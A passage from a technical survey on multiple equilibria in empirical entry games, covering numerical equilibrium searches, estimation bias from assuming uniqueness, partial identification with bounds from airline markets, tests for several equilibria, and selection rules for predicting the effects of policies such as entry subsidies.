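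Chawla and colleagues exclude reserve prices because they would hide some bidders' types, and show that the seller loses little revenue without them. Their method also doesn't apply directly to the payment rule Google used for search advertising, in which winners pay prices based on the next highest bid.

### How an entry game breaks the conditions

In the earlier example, two firms each have t = 1 and lose 2 from competition. Neither has a dominant action, because each wants to enter only if the other doesn't. Rosen's condition fails, even if we treat the probability of entering as the firm's action. Best replies aren't a contraction either, since when the rival's probability of entering is near 1/2, a tiny change in it can switch a firm from certainly entering to certainly staying out.

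Private costs smooth out this jump, which is why the game with normal costs and d = 2 has one equilibrium. Let a be 1, so each firm enters with probability 1/2. Suppose a reform then doubles the size of the market, so that a becomes 2 and d becomes 4, while private costs stay the same. The new game has three equilibria:

| Firm A enters | Firm B enters | Both enter | Neither enters |
|---|---|---|---|
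| 97% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3% | 97% | 3% | 3% |

The analyst can't say whether both firms will be in a quarter of markets or almost none, even though the old game had a unique equilibrium and the reform didn't change any firm's type. Some predictions still hold, such as the average number of firms, which is one in every row.

The middle equilibrium is also unstable, unlike the other two. If we start near it and let the firms take turns replying to each other, their entry probabilities move towards one of the other equilibria. If we start near either of those, the probabilities move back to it. But a program that starts both firms at the same probability and treats them identically at every step can find only the unstable equilibrium.

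### A search through 100 million entry games

Blevins and Jeong studied how often this happens when firms can enter and leave repeatedly. In their model, described earlier for a single firm, two firms each get chances to enter or leave at random times, on average λ times a year. The firms never move at the same moment, which removes one source of multiple equilibria. Multiple equilibria are still possible, though, because each firm cares about what its rival will do later.

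They first looked for a proof of uniqueness, using a contraction argument about the value to each firm of being in each state of the market:

1. Let U be the largest difference in a firm's yearly profit between any two states, and Ψ the difference between its one-off payoffs from leaving and entering. In any equilibrium, a firm's values in two states differ by at most M = (U + λΨ)/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate.
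2. Take two guesses about all these values that differ by at most δ. The rival's probability of entering or leaving then differs by at most 2cδ, where c is the highest density of the random private gains and losses that affect its choice.
3. Each such move by the rival changes the firm's own value by at most M, so the two guesses lead to further differences of at most 2cMδ whenever the rival can move.
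4. If discounting outweighs this effect, which requires 2cλM < ρ, recalculating the values brings the two guesses closer together, and there can be only one equilibrium.

Substituting for M gives the condition ρ² > 2cλ(U + λΨ), which is very demanding. Suppose a firm earns 2 a year when alone in the market and nothing when its rival is also there, pays 2 to enter, receives 1 on leaving, and can move about once a year. With the standard logit distribution for the random gains and losses, c is 1/4, and the condition requires a discount rate above 158% a year. Blevins and Jeong's numerical search found a single equilibrium for these payoffs at a discount rate of 5%.

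There is a better condition for the special case in which firms recover their whole entry cost on leaving. The rival's presence then reduces the value of entering by the same amount in every equilibrium, so eight equations reduce to two. With logit gains and losses, the equilibrium is unique at any discount rate if competition costs a firm less than 3.68λ a year.

Blevins and Jeong searched for equilibria in 100 million combinations of profits, costs, discount rates and move frequencies, using at least 5,000 starting points for each. They found one equilibrium in 96.69% of cases and several in 3.31%, nearly always three. The share with several is low partly because they included such a wide range of cases. A firm has most reason to care whether its rival stays when one firm can make money but two can't, the discount rate is at most 5%, and moves aren't too rare. Among those markets, 16% had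 several equilibria.

Costly entry and low scrap values also make multiple equilibria more likely, because they commit a firm already in the market to staying. Multiple equilibria are most common when firms can move neither very rarely nor very often. Firms that can almost never move barely interact, and if they can move all the time, a firm's presence in the market today is little guide to whether it will be there tomorrow, so it doesn't deter the rival.

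Of the cases with several equilibria, 99.49% had the same pattern as the enlarged market above, with two stable mirror-image equilibria and an unstable symmetric one. The long-run chance that both firms are in the market is the same in both stable equilibria, but the firms swap roles. In the median case, the share of time firm 1 is active differs by 81 percentage points between the two.

Other games have far more equilibria than this. Blevins and Jeong cite work by Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010) on firms that become more efficient by producing but can forget what they have learned. In their model, multiple equilibria mostly occur where learning and forgetting roughly balance, and the equilibrium is unique if forgetting never happens or is certain. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2016) showed that some models of price competition can have hundreds of millions of equilibria.

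### An estimator that assumes uniqueness

Assuming uniqueness can distort the payoff estimates before the analyst uses them to predict play in the new game. Blevins and Jeong simulated 200 markets for 25 years each, all in the same stable equilibrium, and repeated this 500 times. They then estimated the payoffs with a common method. For each set of payoffs they tried, they solved for one equilibrium, assumed it was the only one, and calculated how well it explained the data.

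The program picked the wrong equilibrium in all 500 repetitions. It began each solution with identical values for the two firms, so it could only find the symmetric equilibrium, which was the unstable one. To make the data fit, it had to distort the payoffs:

| | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit of a firm alone | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Yearly loss from competition | 4.00 | 3.67 |
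| Entry cost | 2.00 | 2.88 |

This happened even though the search for the best payoffs started from the true ones. More data wouldn't have helped, because the program would still have compared the data with the wrong equilibrium. When the data came from the unstable equilibrium, the program was right every time, but only because that happened to be the equilibrium it could find.

A two-step method did much better. It first estimates how often firms enter and leave directly from the data, so it starts from the equilibrium the firms played. This requires the separate assumption that firms in all the markets played the same equilibrium. The method identified the stable equilibrium in 99.6% of repetitions. Repeating the second step until the estimates settled raised this to 100%, but when the data came from the unstable equilibrium, it led to the wrong one every time.

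### What several equilibria do to a subsidy prediction

An analyst who knows the correct payoffs and which equilibrium the firms used to play still has to specify which one they will play after a policy change. Blevins and Jeong added a fixed entry subsidy to 10,000 of their cases with several equilibria. They then measured how much the equilibria's predictions differed in the cases that still had more than one.

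| Entry subsidy | Cases that still have several equilibria | Median gap in share of time with both firms, all equilibria | The same, stable equilibria only | Median gap in firm 1's share of time in the market, stable equilibria only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 53% | 0.14 | 0 | 0.80 |

A competition authority can usually get a clear answer about how often the market will have two firms if it ignores unstable equilibria, but a regional government can't get one about whether its local firm will survive. The main danger for the competition authority is using software that finds only the symmetric equilibrium. In a typical case, its prediction would then be off by 13 or 14 percentage points.

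The stable equilibria agree only if the two firms are identical, so that swapping their roles leaves the market as a whole unchanged. Blevins and Jeong warn that the equilibria may not agree if one firm has lower costs. Which firm serves the market could then also affect how often the other enters. Instability is also a weaker reason for ignoring an equilibrium than it may sound. In this study, an equilibrium is stable if repeatedly recalculating the firms' values from nearby starting points leads back to it, but real firms may not adjust the way this calculation does.

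The policy itself can restore uniqueness. Larger subsidies made multiple equilibria less common, because firms that can enter cheaply are less committed to staying. Blevins and Jeong also tried setting the subsidy so that firms recover all of their remaining entry cost when they leave, the special case their better condition covers. This required a positive subsidy in 9,090 of the 10,000 cases. The condition guaranteed a single equilibrium in 61% of them, and the search found only one in 78%.

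### What a numerical search can establish

If a search finds two candidate equilibria, and the analyst confirms that both satisfy the equilibrium conditions, the game has more than one equilibrium. A search that finds only one may have missed others that no starting point led to. Blevins and Jeong therefore use "unique" in their numerical results to mean only that their search found one equilibrium.

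Several signs can reveal an incomplete search. Games like Blevins and Jeong's almost always have an odd number of equilibria, so finding two suggests that a third is missing. Games with identical firms should have at least one symmetric equilibrium, so finding none is also a warning sign. If the only equilibrium found is unstable, the search has probably missed a stable pair. When Blevins and Jeong saw any of these signs, they searched again from more starting points. They still found no equilibrium in one of the 100 million cases, although a theorem guarantees that one exists.

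A search can also show whether a proven condition is stricter than necessary. Blevins and Jeong's general condition covered only 1% of the cases in which the search found one equilibrium. But when they relaxed the limit on ρ² by a factor of 2.2, they found a case that met the relaxed condition and had several equilibria. So the general condition can't be relaxed much without using more information about the particular game.

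For some games, a computer can find every equilibrium. Iskhakov and colleagues do this for games in which part of the state can only move in one direction, such as a technology that never gets worse. The program can solve the final stages first and work backwards, keeping track of every equilibrium at each stage. Entry and exit don't have this structure, because firms can return to a state they have left, so an analyst predicting the effects of an entry subsidy usually has to search from many starting points. At least some of those starting points should treat the firms differently.

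## Multiple equilibria in the data

Multiple equilibria can also cause problems in the old game. Players' behavior there depends on both their payoffs and which equilibrium they were playing, and the analyst sees only the combined result. Henry, Méango and Queyranne (2015) note that having several equilibria is conceptually different from failing to identify payoffs, but that the first often leads to the second. Failing to identify payoffs can make a prediction wrong even if the new game has a unique equilibrium.

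### A game that doesn't say who enters

Take the earlier entry game in which each firm earns t if it is alone in a market and t − d if its rival also enters, and both firms know both values of t. Let each t be uniform on [−1, 2], independently of the other, and let d be 1. Assume for now that firms don't randomise. A firm with t below 0 stays out, a firm with t above 1 always enters, and a firm in between enters only if its rival stays out. Each of these happens a third of the time, so there are nine equally likely cases:

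| | Firm 2's t is below 0 | Firm 2's t is between 0 and 1 | Firm 2's t is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's t is below 0 | Neither enters | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 enters |
| Firm 1's t is between 0 and 1 | Firm 1 enters | Firm 1 or firm 2 enters | Firm 2 enters |
| Firm 1's t is above 1 | Firm 1 enters | Firm 1 enters | Both enter |

Both firms enter with probability 1/9, and neither enters with probability 1/9. Firm 1 enters alone with probability 1/3 if firm 2 always gets the contested markets in the middle cell, and with probability 4/9 if firm 1 always gets them.

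This is an *incomplete model*, one that predicts a set of possible outcomes without saying which occurs. Jovanovic's *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (1989) is an early analysis of such models. Tamer's *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (2003) distinguishes them from incoherent models, which are logically inconsistent. Standard estimation doesn't work here because it requires a single probability for each outcome, which an incomplete model doesn't provide. If the analyst uses the probability that each outcome is an equilibrium, the four probabilities in this example add up to 10/9.

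Now suppose the analyst knows how t is distributed but not how much each firm loses from competition. Call these losses d₁ and d₂. In the data, firm 1 is alone in 4/9 of markets, firm 2 is alone in 1/3, both enter 1/9 and neither enters 1/9. Perhaps the firms are equally hurt by competition, and firm 1 gets every contested market because it usually moves faster. But there is another explanation, in which firm 1 has a profit advantage and firm 2 gets the contested markets:

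| | Firm 1 gets contested markets | Firm 1 has a profit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's loss from competition | 1 | 0.50 |
| Firm 2's loss from competition | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of markets that are contested | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Who enters the contested markets | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
| Firm 1 alone | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Firm 2 alone | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Both firms | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Many other pairs of losses (d₁, d₂) also fit the data. Both firms enter with probability (2 − d₁)(2 − d₂)/9, which matches the data only if (2 − d₁)(2 − d₂) = 1. Firm 1 entering alone is the only equilibrium in (5 − 2d₁)/9 of all markets. That can't exceed 4/9, the share of markets where firm 1 is alone, so d₁ is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning for firm 2, d₂ is at least 1, which means that d₁ is at most 1. The identified set therefore runs from (1, 1) to (0.50, 1.33).

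Suppose a regulator now requires firm 1 to serve every market. The new game has a unique equilibrium, because firm 2 enters when its t exceeds d₂. Even so, the analyst can predict only that firm 2 will enter between 22% and 33% of markets. The old data give a much narrower prediction for a subsidy of 0.5 to each entrant. Both firms would then enter between 25.0% and 25.9% of markets, whichever losses in the identified set are correct.

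### Adding a selection rule

The analyst could get a single answer by assuming an equilibrium selection rule. If a coin toss decides who gets each contested market, the only losses that fit the data are 0.72 for firm 1 and 1.22 for firm 2. The analyst would then predict that firm 2 enters 26% of markets when firm 1 must serve every market. But if firm 1 gets all the contested markets in the data, the true share is 33%. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) makes the same point about real applications, where several plausible selection rules can lead to notably different conclusions about competition.

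In *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) estimate the selection rule along with the payoffs. They give each equilibrium a score based on features such as whether it maximises the players' joint profit, and players choose an equilibrium with probability proportional to e raised to its score. For example, if maximising joint profit adds 1 to the score and the game has two equilibria that are otherwise alike, players choose the more profitable one 73% of the time.

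Bajari and colleagues applied this to contractors deciding whether to bid for highway work in California. Contractors were more likely to play an equilibrium if it maximised joint profit or involved randomising, and less likely if another equilibrium was better for everyone. To estimate such a rule, the analyst has to find all the equilibria of many games, and one game with five players and two actions each could take up to 20 minutes. They used a simulation shortcut that reduced the time for the whole estimation to less than a day in their tests.

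De Paula warns that assuming the wrong form for the selection rule will probably distort the payoff estimates too. The two-firm example shows why. If the data consist only of the four outcome shares, any rule that gives firm 1 a fixed share of the contested markets fits perfectly, and each share implies different losses. To estimate the rule, the analyst needs more variation in the data, such as cost differences that affect one firm but not the other.

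### Using what the equilibria have in common

In the two-firm game, the equilibria differ in which firm enters but not in the number of entrants, which is zero in 1/9 of markets, one in 7/9 and two in 1/9. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss used the fixed number of entrants in 1990 to estimate a model of car dealers entering local markets, and Steven Berry did the same for airlines in 1992. If the analyst assumes that both firms lose the same amount, d, from competition, then (2 − d)² = 1 and d is exactly 1.

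This approach ignores which firms entered, which can be useful information. If the losses may differ, the analyst can infer only that (2 − d₁)(2 − d₂) = 1 from the number of entrants, so d₁ could be anything from 0 to 1.5. Using the firms' identities narrowed d₁ to between 0.5 and 1.

If firms can randomise, the number of entrants can also differ between equilibria. When both values of t are between 0 and 1, and both losses are 1, there is an equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability equal to its rival's t. On average, both firms then enter a quarter of the contested markets, and neither enters another quarter. The overall share of markets with two firms could range from 11.1% to 13.9%, depending on how often firms play this equilibrium.

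With three firms, the number of entrants can differ between equilibria even if no firm randomises. Suppose a large airline earns 2 if it enters alone and 1.5 less for each small rival that enters. Each of two small airlines earns 1 alone, 0.5 less if the other small one enters, and 2 less if the large one does. If the large airline enters, neither small one can make money. If both small airlines enter, each earns 0.5, and the large one would lose 1 by joining them. The game therefore has an equilibrium with one entrant and another with two.

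In some games, the equilibria have nothing in common that helps us estimate payoffs. De Paula discusses an example from Jovanovic in which two players each decide whether to act. Each player's cost of acting is drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1]. Acting brings a benefit k < 1, but only if the other player acts too. It is always an equilibrium for neither to act. It is also an equilibrium for both to act if both costs are below k, which happens with probability k². If we treat "both" and "neither" as a single outcome, that outcome has probability 1 for every k, so we learn nothing about k.

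The separate shares still restrict k. If both players act in 9% of cases, k² must be at least 0.09, so k is at least 0.3. It is exactly 0.3 if players act together whenever they can, and 0.6 if they do so in only a quarter of those cases.

### Bounds from airline markets

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, turned this reasoning into a method for larger games that doesn't require a selection rule. An outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and can't occur more often than it is an equilibrium at all. For any candidate payoffs, a computer can find these limits by simulation:

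1. Draw the part of each firm's profit that the analyst can't observe.
2. Find every set of entrants that is an equilibrium, meaning that no entrant loses money and no other firm could profit by joining.
3. Add one to the upper count for each equilibrium. If there is only one, add one to its lower count as well.
4. After many draws, compare the resulting limits with the observed frequencies. Keep the candidate payoffs if the frequencies lie within the limits, allowing for sampling error.

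Ciliberto and Tamer applied this to 2,742 pairs of US airports in the second quarter of 2001. They treated American, Delta, United and Southwest as separate players, and combined four medium-sized carriers into a fifth and the small low-cost carriers into a sixth. With six players, there are 64 possible sets of entrants. The model included each airline's presence at the two airports, a measure of its cost based on the distance to its hubs, and market features such as population and income.

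They first estimated a model like Berry's, in which every airline's entry lowers its rivals' profits by the same amount, and then let the effect differ between airlines. The ranges below are 95% confidence regions. The effects have no natural units, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

| | Same competitive effect for every airline | Different competitive effects |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of American's entry on a rival's profit | −14.2 to −10.6 | −10.9 to −8.8 |
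| Effect of small low-cost carriers' entry | −14.2 to −10.6 | −19.6 to −14.6 |
| Effect of longer distance on profit | 4.4 to 7.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Markets where the equilibria differ in which airlines enter | 84% | 95% |
| Markets where the equilibria differ in how many enter | 0% | 52% |

Assuming equal effects guarantees that all equilibria have the same number of airlines, but it also changes other estimates, such as the effect of distance. Without that assumption, the number of airlines differs across equilibria in about half of the markets, so an analyst can't safely use it to avoid the problem of multiple equilibria. But that share depends heavily on the model, ranging from 7% to 65% across the other versions that allowed different effects.

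The results don't depend on a selection rule, but Ciliberto and Tamer did assume that unobserved profits are normally distributed, that airlines don't randomise, and that each airline takes the rest of its network as given when deciding whether to serve a route. The model's fit was modest, since the airlines serving a market formed one of the predicted equilibria only about a third of the time. Ciliberto and Tamer also predicted the effect of lifting restrictions on flights from Dallas Love Field, and this prediction can be compared with what airlines did afterwards.

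An analyst can narrow the bounds by finding markets where one firm's decision is almost certain. In the two-firm game, suppose firm 2 has such low costs in some markets that it always enters. Firm 1 will enter a third of those markets if its loss from competition is 1, and half of them if its loss is 0.5. Tamer proved that this approach can point identify payoffs if a variable affects only one firm's profit and varies enough to settle that firm's decision.

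Ciliberto and Tamer found that long airline routes are much less attractive to Southwest but not to the large carriers, so an analyst can use these routes to study the large carriers with little interference from Southwest. But the estimates then rely on a few extreme markets and improve only slowly as the analyst collects more data.

### Finding the sharp identified set

An identified set is *sharp* if it contains only payoffs that could have produced the data under some selection rule. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) explains that the simple limits on each outcome's probability give the sharp set in the two-firm entry game when firms don't randomise. In larger games, these limits can allow payoffs that could not have produced the data under any selection rule.

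Suppose four firms could enter each market, but each market has room for only one. Under one set of candidate payoffs, each firm is the only possible entrant in 15% of markets. In another 20%, the entrant could be firm 1 or firm 2, and in the last 20%, it could be firm 3 or firm 4. Each firm's share should therefore be between 15% and 35%. If the observed shares are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, all four are within their limits. But firms 1 and 2 together can have at most 15 + 15 + 20 = 50% of markets, and they have 70%, so the candidate payoffs must be wrong.

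The limits on separate outcomes miss this because they allow firm 1 and firm 2 both to win the same contested markets. When players don't randomise, the analyst can get the sharp set by checking, for every group of outcomes, that the group's observed share doesn't exceed the probability that at least one outcome in it is an equilibrium. *Set Identification in Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Galichon and Henry, 2011) gives a finite list of inequalities that characterises the identified set, and efficient ways to check them.

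Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, give a test that also works when players randomise. Choose any weight uₖ for each outcome k, and let Pₖ be its observed share. For each possible draw of the unobserved profits, find the equilibrium with the highest expected weight, and call that weight H(u). Then payoffs belong to the sharp set if and only if

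Σ uₖPₖ ≤ average of H(u)

for every choice of weights. In the four-firm example, give a weight of 1 to entry by firm 1 or firm 2 and 0 to the other outcomes. The left-hand side is 0.70 and the right-hand side is 0.50, so the payoffs fail.

The condition is necessary because the right-hand side is the highest average weight that any selection rule could produce. Passing for every set of weights is also sufficient, because the outcome distributions that selection rules can produce form a convex set (any mixture of two of them is also in the set). If the observed distribution lies outside that set, some choice of weights separates it from the set, and the condition fails for those weights. A computer can search for such weights efficiently, and the analyst never has to specify a selection rule.

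Checking every group of outcomes quickly becomes impractical as games get larger. A game with six airlines has 64 outcomes, which form about 18 billion billion groups. Researchers have found ways to skip many of them, but Li and Henry (2026) say in *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models* that the remaining list is often still too long. Analysts then commonly check only some of the inequalities, and it is hard to know how much information they lose.

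Li and Henry instead summarise the data with a few simple statistics, such as regressions of entry on firms' characteristics. For each set of payoffs, they calculate how closely any selection rule could match those statistics, and keep the payoffs if the match is good enough. In a simulated game with 100 potential entrants and 5,000 observations, testing one set of payoffs took about one to three seconds on a desktop computer. The result isn't generally sharp, but the analyst knows which features of the data it uses and can add more. Adding rivals' characteristics to the regressions made the confidence intervals for the effects of competition much shorter.

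Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026), in *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference in Models*, keep the unknown selection rule in the calculation and measure the distance between the observed distribution and the closest one the model can produce. In the four-firm example, this distance is 0.20, because 20% of markets would have to move to a different firm to match the model. They calculate or bound the distance with linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem. Their method gives the known sharp set in Tamer's entry game. It can also include some restrictions on the selection rule, and such restrictions may break the convexity that Beresteanu and colleagues rely on.

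### Pooling markets that play different equilibria

The two-step method described earlier starts from observed entry rates. An analyst who estimates those rates by pooling similar markets has to assume that the markets are all in the same equilibrium, as they were in Blevins and Jeong's simulations.

In the enlarged market from earlier, each firm enters if its standard normal private cost is below 2 minus four times its rival's probability of entering. Firm A enters 97% of the time and firm B 3% in one stable equilibrium, and the roles are reversed in the other. Suppose the data come from markets in different equilibria, with three-quarters in the one that favours A and the rest in the one that favours B. Over all markets, A enters 73.5% of the time and B 26.5%.

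The analyst now looks for an a and a d, the same for both firms, that make these averages best replies. A standard normal cost is below 0.63 about 73.5% of the time, so the analyst solves

a − 0.265d = 0.63 and a − 0.735d = −0.63.

This gives an a of about 1.34 and a d of about 2.67, but the true values are 2 and 4. The analyst has underestimated the effect of competition by a third, and data from more markets would only make the wrong estimates look more precise. The error arises because no firm ever faced a rival that entered 26.5% or 73.5% of the time.

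De Paula suggests that assuming a single equilibrium is more reasonable when the markets are geographically or culturally close and firms share the same conventions. If the analyst observes each market many times, they can estimate each market's entry rates separately. Different markets can then be in different equilibria, as long as each market stays in the same equilibrium across observations.

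Even if firms play a single equilibrium under each set of market conditions, that may not be enough to estimate entry rates reliably. A small change in population, say, could create new equilibria or make firms switch between existing ones, so that entry rates jump. Analysts usually estimate entry rates by averaging over markets with similar conditions, and near a jump this average combines markets where firms play different equilibria.

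### Testing for several equilibria

Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang published a test in 2012 that uses the correlation between firms' decisions. If private costs are independent, then so are the decisions within any one equilibrium, because neither firm can react to the other's cost. Combining different equilibria creates a correlation. If a share λ of markets is in one equilibrium and the rest are in another, the covariance between the decisions is

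λ(1 − λ) × (difference in A's entry rate) × (difference in B's entry rate).

In the example, this is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.94 × (−0.94), or about −0.17. The two firms both enter in only 3% of markets, whereas they would both enter in 19% if their decisions were independent. The analyst can conclude that the data contain more than one equilibrium.

The sign of the correlation also shows whether firms hurt or benefit each other. If they hurt each other, B enters less often in an equilibrium where A enters more often, so the correlation is negative. If they benefit from each other's presence, it is positive. De Paula and Tang's result also covers games with more than two players, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many equilibria there are.

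The test doesn't work for firms that know each other's profits. In the opening game, where t is uniform and firm 1 gets all the contested markets, firm 1 enters 5/9 of markets and firm 2 enters 4/9. If the firms decided independently, both would enter 25% of markets, but both enter only 11%. Much of this gap comes from firms reacting to what they know about their rival, and would exist even if every market had only one equilibrium.

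In 2016, Taisuke Otsu, Martin Pesendorfer and Yuya Takahashi proposed tests of whether different markets are in different equilibria. These tests rely on repeated observations of the same markets. Suppose an analyst observes two similar markets 20 times each, and A enters 19 times in one and once in the other. If A had the same entry rate in both and its decisions were independent over time, the chance of such an uneven split would be less than one in 100 million, so the analyst shouldn't pool the two markets.

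### Hidden differences between markets

A failed test doesn't prove there are several equilibria, because the markets may differ in ways the analyst can't see. Suppose competition has no effect on profits. Three-quarters of markets are near A's headquarters, where A earns 1.88 before its private cost and B earns −1.88. The rest are near B's headquarters, where these figures are reversed. A firm then enters 97% of the markets near its own headquarters and 3% of the others. The data look exactly the same as in the example with two equilibria, even though each market has only one.

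An analyst who didn't know about the headquarters would wrongly conclude from the correlation that the markets are in different equilibria and that the firms compete. Observing the markets for longer wouldn't help, because the headquarters don't move. Hidden differences can also conceal competition. If both firms know that some markets have unusually strong demand, both will tend to enter them, which could cancel out the negative correlation from competition.

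De Paula notes that analysts usually deal with this by modelling the hidden differences explicitly, or by using repeated observations to allow for them, while assuming a single equilibrium for each kind of market. In 2019, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira studied games that allow for both hidden differences in payoffs and multiple equilibria. An exclusion restriction can help to separate the two. Suppose A's costs rise by 0.5 in some of the markets where it usually enters, and B's costs don't change:

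| | A's entry rate | B's entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cost increase, under either explanation | 97% | 3% |
| After, if the firms compete and stay in the equilibrium that favours A | 90% | 5.5% |
| After, if competition has no effect | 92% | 3% |

B responds only if it cares what A does. But the analyst has to assume that the cost increase didn't make the firms switch to the other equilibrium, and needs enough data to detect a change of 2.5 percentage points.

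*Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) takes a different approach for firms whose private information is correlated. Their decisions can be correlated even under a single equilibrium, so correlation isn't evidence of several. But a single equilibrium still implies other patterns, such as certain quantities always moving in the same direction. If the data don't fit those patterns, that is evidence of several equilibria, provided the rest of the model is right.

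### When several equilibria help

Data from more than one equilibrium can also reveal payoffs that data from a single equilibrium can't. De Paula describes Andrew Sweeting's 2009 study of when radio stations play commercials. Stations might want to play them at the same time as their rivals, or they might just prefer certain times. If every city were in the same equilibrium, these motives would be hard to tell apart.

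Suppose stations choose between two time slots. A station picks the first slot if b + kp exceeds a private cost drawn from a standard normal distribution, where p is the probability that a rival picks that slot and k measures how much stations want to coordinate. If every station in every city picks the first slot with probability 0.8, the analyst learns only that b + 0.8k = 0.84. The analyst can't tell whether stations simply like the first slot (k = 0) or care a lot about coordinating.

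Now suppose stations pick the first slot with probability 0.8 in half of the cities and 0.2 in the others. With enough stations in each city, the analyst can tell the two groups apart and has a second equation, b + 0.2k = −0.84. The two equations have only one solution, k = 2.8 and b = −1.4, so stations want to coordinate and have no overall preference for either slot. Two stations in the same city choose the same slot 68% of the time, compared with 50% if every station chose independently with the national average probability of 0.5.

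Sweeting's approach used this kind of excess clustering within cities. It assumes that payoffs are the same in every city, so the second equilibrium changes only what rivals do, as an experiment would. If stations in some cities preferred the first slot for a local reason the analyst couldn't see, such as the timing of the rush hour, they would cluster in the same way even if they had no wish to coordinate.

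## Predicting when the new game has several equilibria

If the new game has several equilibria, an analyst who knows every firm's payoffs also needs the selection rule that firms will follow, which nobody has observed yet. Whether the missing rule matters depends on the question.

In the two-firm entry game from the last section, each firm's t is uniform on [−1, 2], competition costs each firm 1, and firms don't randomise. The government now adds 0.5 to the profit of every firm that enters. With the subsidy, a firm's profit when alone is uniform on [−0.5, 2.5], so it is negative with probability 1/6, between 0 and 1 with probability 1/3, and above 1 with probability 1/2.

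| | Before the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 1/9 | 1/36 |
| Only firm 1 can enter | 1/3 | 11/36 |
| Only firm 2 can enter | 1/3 | 11/36 |
| Contested: either firm enters, but not both | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Both firms enter | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Average number of entrants | 1 | 11/9 |
| Share of markets firm 1 enters | 4/9 to 5/9 | 5/9 to 6/9 |

The average number of entrants rises by 2/9 whichever firm gets the contested markets. If firm 1 gets the same share of them as before, its entry rate rises by 1/9. But if the selection rule may change, the rise could be anything from 0 (if firm 1 used to get all the contested markets and now gets none) to 2/9 (if it used to get none and now gets all).

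In the data from the last section, firm 1 got every contested market, so it entered 5/9 of all markets. With the subsidy, it will enter 6/9 if it still gets them all, and 5/9 if firm 2 gets them instead. Without knowing which firm will get the contested markets, a government can tell whether the subsidy will increase competition but not whether it will help firm 1.

### Choosing one equilibrium

The simplest way to get a single answer is to pick an equilibrium at one extreme. Jia's 2008 study of entry by large retailers used the equilibrium that is most profitable for one firm. In the subsidy example, this means giving firm 1 every contested market. That makes sense if firm 1 usually moves first, but without such a reason the choice is arbitrary.

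When each player in a game wants to do more as the others do more, the game has a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and an analyst can also check what happens in both. *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games* (Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues, 2014) describes work by Federico Echenique and Ivana Komunjer on such games. They studied export restraints, which are limits an exporting country places on its own sales, and found that the restraints raised prices in both equilibria.

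This is reassuring only if firms don't switch from one extreme to the other. In the subsidy example, firm 1's entry rate rises by exactly 1/9 whether firm 1 always gets the contested markets or firm 2 always does. But if one firm gets them all before the subsidy and the other gets them all after, the rise could be 0 or 2/9.

**Estimating the rule.** Bajari and colleagues, whose scoring rule for equilibria appeared in the last section, estimate the selection rule from the old data so that they can simulate the new game. They illustrate the idea with a game in which one player chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right. Each player earns 1 if they play top-left or bottom-right, and 0 otherwise. Both of these outcomes are equilibria, and there is a third equilibrium in which both players toss coins. Theory gives no reason to prefer top-left to bottom-right, but data can show how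 often players choose each.

Suppose 60% of pairs play top-left, 30% play bottom-right and 10% fail to coordinate. Pairs that toss coins fail half the time, so 20% of pairs must be tossing coins. They account for 5 points each of the top-left and bottom-right shares. The selection rule is therefore 55% top-left, 25% bottom-right and 20% coin-tossing.

This calculation works because the payoffs are known and there are only three equilibria. Larger games can have more equilibria than observable outcomes, so the analyst has to assume a form for the rule, such as a preference for equilibria with high joint profit. Such a rule can also apply to a new game with different actions, where "55% top-left" would be meaningless.

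But the assumed form of the selection rule can also determine the prediction. Suppose firm 1 would earn 0.6 alone in a contested market and firm 2 would earn 0.4. If firms choose the equilibrium with higher joint profit 73% of the time, firm 1 enters in 73% of such markets. A subsidy of 0.5 paid only to firm 2 would raise its profit to 0.9, so the rule predicts that firm 2 would then enter in 73% of them. That prediction is wrong if firm 1 actually gets these markets because it has always been there.

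**Following the current equilibrium.** Analysts can instead start from the equilibrium in the data and follow it as the policy changes payoffs. In 2012, Victor Aguirregabiria proposed a method that, according to Canen and Song, approximates new outcomes locally around their old values. The approach assumes that firms adjust gradually and avoid jumping to a different equilibrium if they can.

This can fail if the government subsidises only firm B in the earlier enlarged market with private costs, where a is 2, d is 4, and the firms are in the equilibrium that favours A.

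| Subsidy to B | A enters | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 99.7% |

Above a subsidy of about 0.70, the equilibrium that favours A disappears, and the only one left favours B. A straight-line extrapolation from the old equilibrium would predict that a subsidy of 0.8 raises B's entry rate to 9%. The approximation is good for small subsidies, but the old data don't show how small they must be. To find out, the analyst has to solve for the equilibrium at each step.

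Borkovsky and colleagues describe the *homotopy method*, in which a computer traces a path of equilibria as a parameter changes, even when the path bends back on itself. Here the path bends at a subsidy of 0.70, and the subsidy then falls to zero at the equilibrium in which each firm enters half the time. The path bends again at −0.70, and the subsidy rises back to zero at the equilibrium that favours B. The path therefore contains all three equilibria of the unsubsidised game. In other games, some equilibria lie on separate paths, and the method can miss them.

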